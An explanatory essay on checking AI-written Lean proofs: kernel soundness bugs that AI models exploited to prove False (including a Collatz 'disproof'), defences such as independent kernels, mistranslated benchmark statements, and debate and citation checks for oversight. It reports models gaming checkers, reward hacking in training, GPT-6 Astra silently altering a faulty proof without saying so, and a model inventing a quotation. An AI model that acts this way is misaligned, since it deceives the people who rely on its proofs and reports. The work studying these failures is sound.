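These checks all end with the kernel, so a mistake there can undo them. Lean's designers kept the kernel simple partly for this reason. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), they had seen occasional reports of inconsistencies in Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, caused by the many interacting features in its kernel. Throughout Lean 3's release history, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel.

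In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in the kernel of Lean 4, the current version, that let hostile code make the kernel accept a proof of False. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 play down the danger, because the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already do damage in cruder ways. Comparator, which keeps such code apart from the kernel, was not vulnerable.

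Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove this for nearly a century. Kumar's file contained no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it. The disproof was partly a stunt for a company whose own proof checker comes with a proof of correctness, and people who reviewed the file could tell it was a cheat.

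On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the Lean team's explanation. The bug concerned inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. When one such type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel built a simplified helper type and checked that. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its data used, the helper type left it out, so the kernel never checked what the prover had put there. A prover could use a meaningless expression as the parameter and derive a contradiction from it.

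Lean would have given an error if the definition had been written as ordinary Lean text, because it checks the parameter before the definition reaches the kernel. The disproof skipped that check by using code to send its definition directly to the kernel. The team posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Unlike the bug that Hulin found, this one survived the export, so Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 warn that a prover could have exploited it even when the user ran comparator.

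Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list another bug, which affected users of comparator, and several extra checks that the developers added as a precaution. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more bugs that made it possible to prove False, and the developers fixed them later that month. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three need a deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to a mathematician who compiles only their own work.

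The security site Openwall (2026) reports that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, responded to the Collatz case by saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Some of these bugs may have sat harmlessly in the kernel for a long time because honest authors had no reason to write the strange inputs that trigger them. Lean 3's clean record may therefore have reflected the honesty of its users as well as the quality of its kernel. Once people began using strong models to look for bugs, they found several within two months.

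### Independent kernels and a verified one

A second kernel, written by other people in another language, is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the first. Lean's June 2026 slides list the official kernel, written in C++, and three others: nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, hosts independent kernels and lets anyone submit a new one. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its developers can look for.

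The July and August bugs show how much this helps. Selsam reported the bugs in the last three rows of the table, and Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe how the other kernels fared.

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't check an unused parameter (the Collatz bug) | Checked the parameter, but an older version had a different bug | Had the same bug |
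| Its answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| It failed to reject an expression whose type was unclear | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| A memory counter could overflow | Not affected | Not reported |

In the case in the second row, the kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal, even when its direct test could not confirm this. An OpenAI agent used this flaw to write two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. The third row shows that independent programmers can make the same mistake.

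Kernels can also share a fault if they use the same components. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, contained bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Only kernels that don't use GMP would have caught those results.

The Collatz case shows a more serious limit, because Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did check the parameter that the official kernel ignored. Because of an unrelated bug, that version of nanoda didn't check one of the names in a certain kind of expression. The disproof put such an expression in the place that the official kernel didn't check, so the same few symbols got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing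 was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at the same time because models capable of finding them had recently become available.

If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one accidental error in a million would get past both. This calculation doesn't apply to a prover that searches for bugs. Such a prover can find a bug in each kernel separately and then write one proof that triggers both, so a second kernel may only double its work. The main reason to expect each further kernel to help is that the bugs may be impossible to combine in one proof. The Lean team concluded that independent checking still works, as long as users keep every kernel up to date.

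The developers also turned the bug into a public test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* contains a definition with a meaningless expression in an unused parameter, and a kernel passes only if it rejects the definition. Tests like this catch known bugs if they return, but they can't show that a kernel has no others.

A verified kernel would come with a proof that it follows Lean's rules on every input. Mario Carneiro and others are working on this with lean4lean. At the time of the Collatz case, inductive types were one of the last unverified parts, and lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied its treatment of them from there. Completing the verification should expose a missing check of this kind, since the proof of correctness would fail there. Breitner's lean-inductive-models instead translates inductive types into simpler ones that are easier to check,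 and it caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs.

The Lean4lean kernel is itself a Lean program, so a proof about its code wouldn't cover faults in the software that runs Lean programs, which is where the memory counter overflowed. The proof would also have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory with some additional axioms is consistent. Most mathematicians would accept that assumption more readily than they would trust a large computer program.

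### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher with a background in computer security bet a code reviewer for Lean's main mathematics library $256, for charity, that a false Lean proof would fool experts within a year. For the researcher to win, an AI-generated proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it. They or others must then take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

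The researcher's argument is mostly about incentives. Companies want tasks that a computer can mark automatically because they can use them to train models by reinforcement learning, and Lean proofs are among the best available. This training often produces models that cheat, as it did for the LongCat team. The researcher wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were discovered because a model in training had exploited them. Experience in security also makes the researcher doubt that anyone can close every gap. One example is Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in computer memory by repeatedly accessing adjacent cells.

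The reviewer agrees that Lean has more soundness bugs and that models will exploit them, but expects people to notice. To go unnoticed, a false proof that gets past the kernel must also look normal under every other kind of inspection. The Collatz disproof didn't, because Lean reports an error when someone writes out the disproof's malformed definition as ordinary text and feeds it back in. Code that interferes with Lean's inner workings has to use a few distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. The data that comparator exports can't run code, so experts can examine it safely with their own tools.

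This argument is weaker for long proofs. The reviewer is confident of finding an exploit in a short file, but much less confident if a model hides one in 100 million lines. The kernel can check a proof of that length, but if the kernel is in doubt, people have to work out where to look, like a debater trying to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Automated inspection helps only if somebody has thought of the right test.

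The two therefore disagree less about Lean than about how quickly people can find a flaw once they suspect one. The terms also favour the reviewer, because a false proof that nobody detects during the year counts as a win for the reviewer. The reviewer admits to having thought least about the case where there is no bug but the theorem's trusted statement is wrong.

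## Does the formally proved statement mean what the reader takes it to mean?

Even if the kernel has no bugs and comparator finds no tampering, the formal statement may not mean what people intended, because somebody first has to translate the original claim into Lean. A prover can benefit from a mistranslation without cheating, because it only has to prove the formal statement.

### How a missing word makes a theorem trivial

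*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem is about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. For n = 4, this means a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 16. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ.

The first four terms are 2, 2, 6 and 12, which fits, but a proof for every n takes some thought. One way is to show that aₙ counts the strings of n zeros and ones that don't repeat a shorter string. Repeatedly moving the first symbol of such a string to the end produces n different strings, so these strings come in groups of n.

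The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the premise also has to hold for n = 0. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, treats the set of divisors of 0 as empty, which makes the sum 0, but the premise requires it to be 2⁰, or 1. No sequence can satisfy this. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a very short proof is enough, and the kernel would also accept a proof that every term of the sequence is 7.

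Subtraction can have the opposite effect. In another FormalMATH problem, M is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains every number in M and at least one other. But Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers |
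|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, N lacks both 1 and 2, so M contains all of N and also 2. The formal statement is therefore false, so no prover can prove it.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a more famous example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. In a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but a prover could easily disprove it and report, accurately, that Lean had accepted a disproof of something named "FermatsLastTheorem".

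### An audit of five benchmarks

Researchers compare provers on collections like FormalMATH, so mistakes in the statements affect the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five such benchmarks. They ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in total if copies of the same problem count separately. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, most of them of these kinds:

| Warning | Number |
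|---|---|
| A division might be by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0 | 1,518 |
| A subtraction of natural numbers might stop at 0 | 796 |
| A function such as a square root or logarithm might get an input outside its usual range | 540 |
| A division of whole numbers might drop the remainder | 538 |
| The file assumes something as an axiom | 199 |
| The checker found a counterexample | 79 |

Most warnings mean only that the checker couldn't rule out a problem. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, it dismissed about a third. The checkers proved a fault in 398 cases. Half of these were ProverBench axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. FormalMATH had 141 proven faults, or about one for every 39 problems.

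These programs can't detect when a sensible statement differs from the original problem. One olympiad problem is to prove an inequality about triangles and find when equality holds, but the Lean version requires only a proof of the inequality. Another is to find f(4, 1981) for a function f that grows extremely fast, but the Lean version requires only a rule that leads from each value to the next.

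Leaving out part of a theorem's conclusion makes the problem easier, but leaving out a premise makes the theorem claim more, so it may become false. For example, an early version of a problem about the midpoints between 997 points didn't require the points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the conclusion that there are at least 1,991 is false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues put both kinds of omission in one category and say that it typically makes problems easier, which is misleading for premises.

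They also misjudge one of their main examples, a textbook exercise about linear maps. They say the theorem needs the premise that the vector space has finite dimension, which the Lean version omits. But the theorem holds in every vector space given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the Lean version is just more general than the textbook's. If specialists looking for mistakes can get this wrong, a quick reading of a formal statement doesn't do much to protect a reader from misjudging it.

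Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The researchers took 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove, so two small provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. When they tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level problems, the scores fell because some of the original statements had been too easy. The first sample contained only faulty problems, so it can't be used to estimate how far typical scores are off.

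Language models are some help in finding mistranslations. On 92 problems with known errors or corrections, GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its reports were right, so a person would have to read about four reports to find one real error. Newer models may well do better, but the person would still need to know what the problem was supposed to mean.

### Proofs that were suspiciously easy

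The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies often test their systems on them. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on its own, but in a weaker wording than Erdős intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Work on other Erdős problems exposed a missing premise in problem 56 and a condition in problem 480 that excluded zero for the wrong variable.

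An easy proof of a problem that has resisted experts for decades is therefore a reason to reread the statement. But a successful proof can sometimes also be evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups on the list. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

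This makes sense if a definition describes the wrong group, because the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were too broad, the list would cover more than it should, which would only make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the two match, but a reader who sees a paper and a checked proof side by side could easily assume that they do.

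### When Lean checks a different proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. The paper has 166 pages, and OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). Here the formal theorem does match the paper's main theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that we still learn little from this about the paper's reasoning, because Lean checked a different proof.

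They begin with a much simpler case. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors without reporting the change and returned a Lean proof that compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the original proof is still wrong.

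The usual way of producing such translations encourages this. The AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. That test doesn't reward staying close to the written proof, and if the written proof contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in an estimate that limits the size of one function's derivatives in terms of another's. To control m derivatives of the first function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the second, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which makes it weaker than the paper's estimate.

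A short calculation shows that the paper's version is also right in this case. The functions are sums of waves with different frequencies. Four extra derivatives reduce the contribution of a wave with frequency k by a factor of about k⁴, and another step in the argument multiplies it by k, which leaves about 1/k³. In two dimensions, roughly k waves have a frequency near k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a slightly more wasteful argument, but this doesn't affect the final theorem.

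The other mismatch, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, one step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how far apart the solutions' velocities are. The bound proved in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different method. Neither bound obviously implies the other, so the Lean proof does not settle whether the paper's bound is correct.

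Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra about both estimates. They began their questions by saying they were concerned about a mistranslation, which invites the sort of agreement that Petrov and colleagues measured in *BrokenMath*. But they quote the Lean code, so the mismatches don't depend on the model's opinion. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. OpenAI described the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which is a weaker claim than that it translates every step. The dispute is therefore about the written proof and doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

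Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a given equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark only makes sense if such an n exists. For the equation x + y = n, it doesn't, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A Lean version can still compile, because Mathlib defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. They show that no program can decide in general whether n exists, even if it could look up whether any given computation ever stops.

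The result is about all possible texts. A translator could still always avoid this particular mistake by refusing to continue without a proof that n exists, though it would then reject some meaningful texts.

Actual translators have had more ordinary problems. In spring 2026, Meta said that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Meta reported that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but a reader who went through the formalised statements could not find one without a fatal error.

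### A correct answer to the official question

The Navier–Stokes proof also raised a question of meaning that even a perfect translation couldn't have settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its official wording of the problem allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and that three mathematicians soon proved OpenAI's method can't work in that case.

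The formal statement matched the official wording, but that wording was broader than the problem most experts cared about. It is debatable whether this counts as a loophole, since real fluids are subject to forces such as gravity and the Clay Institute had written the option down in 2000. Formalisation can't resolve this kind of disagreement, but it does show which of the two problems someone has solved.

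### The Riemann hypothesis and Buzzard's four questions

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed and is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It says that all the function's other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments and no readable paper. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes case can't arise here, because there is no written proof for the Lean code to differ from.

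Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to the first three and found no sign of the problem in the fourth.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined |
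| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof |

The first question was much easier to answer because the definition was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe building the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They had no proof of the hypothesis, so they had no reason to choose a definition that would make one easier. They also used the same theory to prove known theorems, such as Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like 3,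 7, 11, 15, which would have been hard with a badly wrong definition.

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's functions must return something for every input, so the library supplies a filler value there. The definition excludes 1 so that this value can't matter.

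By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the necessary definitions. If an AI system proved that statement, people would have to read those lines to find out what it had proved.

Robin's inequality provided a second check on the meaning. It gives an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors, and it is true for all numbers above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove this inequality. Its statement doesn't mention the zeta function, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of that function can read the inequality instead.

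The second question can take a lot of computing power to answer, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland (2026) published the exported proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so that others could check it without compiling anything. One checker, con-leche, finished in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

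Con-leche was also the strongest answer to the fourth question, because it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. Breitner had only just created it, in response to that summer's kernel bugs (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A second checker, con-ron, has a similar guarantee.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier writes that the kernel was still running on the full export the following morning, although it had already accepted every file of the compiled code separately. The joint statement may refer to this earlier check. The difference hardly affects the case for the proof, because several other checkers had accepted the whole export.

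Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, the close relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences like the one above. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. Someone who sees only that name in a headline could miss this limit, which is clear in the formal statement.

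### A proof that nobody can yet explain

These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but give almost no idea why. Alpöge's four-page note sketches the approach, which adapts a method for proving a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. He says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

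On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different attempt at the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find in the draft.

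Readers could do this because the draft is written for people, who can isolate and dispute its claims. Experts again have to judge whether a reported problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it. The kernel has already checked every claim in Alpöge's proof, which settles any such dispute, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere has to start from about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no guide to which ones matter.

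Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument a great deal, and he plans a proper write-up and talks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks extracting the ideas will take years. Whoever writes the first readable account will face the problem Bastounis and colleagues describe. The theorem will be true even if the explanation is wrong, so readers who think Lean has checked the explanation could miss an error in it for a long time.

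## What rules can be set for arguments about matters outside mathematics?

The proof checker Lean can check every step of a proof about prime numbers, but an argument about medicine, law or engineering also depends on facts that nobody can derive from axioms. Strict rules on each step still work on such arguments, but they mostly shift the prover's freedom from how it draws inferences to which premises it uses.

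### One recommendation, in prose and in steps

Suppose a prover writes: "In a trial, 60 of 1,000 people on a placebo had a stroke within a year, compared with 40 of 1,000 on the drug. The drug therefore cuts the risk of stroke by a third, so doctors should offer it to people over 80." The trial is invented, but the form of the argument is common. Here is the same argument in numbered steps:

| Line | Claim | Basis | Can a logic checker settle it? |
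|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 1,000 people on the placebo and 40 of 1,000 on the drug had a stroke | premise | no |
| 2 | Strokes were a third less common in the drug group | line 1 | yes |
| 3 | The drug caused the whole difference | premise | no |
| 4 | The drug cut the risk of stroke in the trial by a third | lines 2 and 3 | yes |
| 5 | The drug works as well in people over 80 as it did in the trial | premise | no |
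| 6 | The drug cuts the risk of stroke in people over 80 by a third | lines 4 and 5 | yes |
| 7 | Doctors should offer people over 80 any drug that does this | premise | no |
| 8 | Doctors should offer this drug to people over 80 | lines 6 and 7 | yes |

The checker would accept all four inferences even if the drug were useless. The numbered version is still better than the prose, which stated only one of the four premises. A reader can now ask whether anyone in the trial was over 80, or whether the drug has side effects. If it causes serious bleeding in 30 of every 1,000 people, preventing 20 strokes may not justify using it. Weighing those outcomes is partly a matter of values, so even perfect data wouldn't settle line 7.

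A prover can also make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all of the above is true, then the conclusion is true". Banning invalid steps therefore still allows false conclusions, but it forces the prover to put the mistake in a premise, where somebody has to notice it.

*Elenchus* (2026) leaves it to a person to decide which inferences hold. A language model questions the person's position and brings up connections they hadn't considered. This suits someone who knows the subject, but a verifier without that knowledge needs some other protection against false premises.

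### Quotations that a program has checked

One option is to let provers quote a source and have a program confirm that the quoted words appear in it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested this with people. The provers, most of them from a university debating team, read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The verifier couldn't see the story and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In each turn, a prover could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word. For comparison, some verifiers questioned a single prover, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

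In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with language models as provers. They used a program to mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told verifiers to trust only the verified ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win such debates.

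| Study | Provers | Verifiers | Correct with a lone prover | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | people | people | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | people | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | 68% | 77% |

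These models are now old, but one comparison is still informative. Khan and colleagues ran the debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model verifier did best when the provers could only quote and worst when they could only argue, because it is easy to invent a story that fits the wrong answer. The provers' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers still allowed both in their main experiments, because people find quotations without explanation unnatural to read.

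Checking that quotations are accurate doesn't stop a prover from choosing them selectively. Lone human provers who defended a wrong answer won 40 per cent of the time. Lone provers overall also quoted more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, so more evidence did not make the verifier safer. When a lone prover shows no passage that contradicts its answer, the verifier can't tell whether none exists or the prover is hiding it. In Khan and colleagues' human trials, the verifier's failure to obtain the key passage contributed to 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts with a lone prover.

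An opponent can supply the missing passage, but has to find it first. In 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest prover had chosen its quotations badly. In 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, which reduces completeness.

A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. One debate from Arnesen and colleagues was about why a family was travelling through space. One prover quoted a character who says "We can have all the babies we want" and called this proof that the family were missionaries. The line is in the story, but wanting a large family doesn't show that they were missionaries.

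The trained debaters quoted 96 per cent more words than before training. Models trained to persuade a verifier without an opponent quoted 70 per cent less, though that drop was barely significant. The debaters hardly seemed to benefit from answering each other, since verifiers were just as accurate after a single round, when neither side had seen the other's case.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine sets of questions, three of which came with a text that only the provers could read. On those three, all but the weakest verifier did better with a debate than alone, but every verifier did best when it read the text itself. On the other six, which had no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over the verifier answering alone. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from showing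 the verifier parts of a text it couldn't otherwise see.

### When the source is genuine and the conclusion is false

Later experiments moved from science fiction to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o reference sources on COVID-19 and had it argue with citations. People judged claims correctly 63.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 70.1 per cent after it. With a lone prover, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

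When the lone provers argued for the truth, people who had started out wrong changed their minds in 75 per cent of sessions, and when they argued for a falsehood, people who had started out right ended up wrong in 51 per cent. An argument with proper citations was therefore only about one and a half times as likely to change someone's mind when it was right as when it was wrong.

In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately built misleading arguments from genuine evidence. They collected 6,614 YouTube videos, about a third of them scams, and had GPT-5.5 argue for the wrong label using only real quotations and frames. Two videos offer free gift cards for about 30 seconds of using an app. One promotes a fake "generator" that makes viewers install an app to unlock a code, and the other describes an ordinary rewards scheme. A prover can make either look like the other by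 quoting the offer and leaving out how the reward works.

In this system, a program checks where each quotation comes from, and a trained verifier decides what follows from it. The verifier resisted the misleading arguments better than larger models did. But it was trained partly on other arguments by GPT-5.5, so a prover with different tricks might mislead it more often.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A program can test whether a link opens, but somebody has to judge whether the source is relevant and supports the claim. In one example, the claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the source defines it as an infinite one. Six language models did not all agree on 263 decisions about relevance and 115 about support.

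Even the mechanical part can go wrong if a language model does it. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers altered legal citations and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the text. In one case, they changed page 364 to page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence that wasn't on the page. For about two-thirds of the altered citations it missed, its explanation referred to text that the page didn't contain. An exact search for the quoted words would not make this mistake.

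Rules can also limit the length of arguments. Khan and colleagues did this because model verifiers preferred longer ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic with no word limit learned to write more and more, and soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error.

The newest debates with no hidden text give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about little-known technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but didn't improve with a lone prover. Among the model verifiers, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance.

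*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its tests on programs and logic puzzles, a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the verifier at recognising wrong answers, and the verifier did much less checking of its own when it had a critic's opinion, which it summarised as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, but this one is plausible, and it suggests that rules requiring models to cite evidence should also require the evidence to be checked.

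### A duty to provide papers or code

Samuel Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, proposed both duties in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), which describes training two AI provers on a human verifier's confidence in their answers. The provers must back up factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the verifier can run. The verifier should reach a confident verdict only after seeing a fully satisfactory case. If one side argues much better but leaves a question unanswered, the verifier can still put the odds at 50–50.

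Under this rule, the prover in the stroke example could link to the trial report for line 1 and provide a program that recalculates the difference in line 2. For line 3, it could cite the report's description of how the researchers assigned people to the two groups. Line 5 needs evidence about people over 80. If nobody has studied them, the verifier should withhold judgement, even if the drug does work for them. Code has a similar limit, because running it shows what it calculates but not whether its data are right.

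Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts reached are reliable. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, they lost about a third of the questions, but accuracy rose from 88 to 94 per cent. This filter is imperfect because people can be overconfident. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people who were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate were right only 88 per cent of the time.

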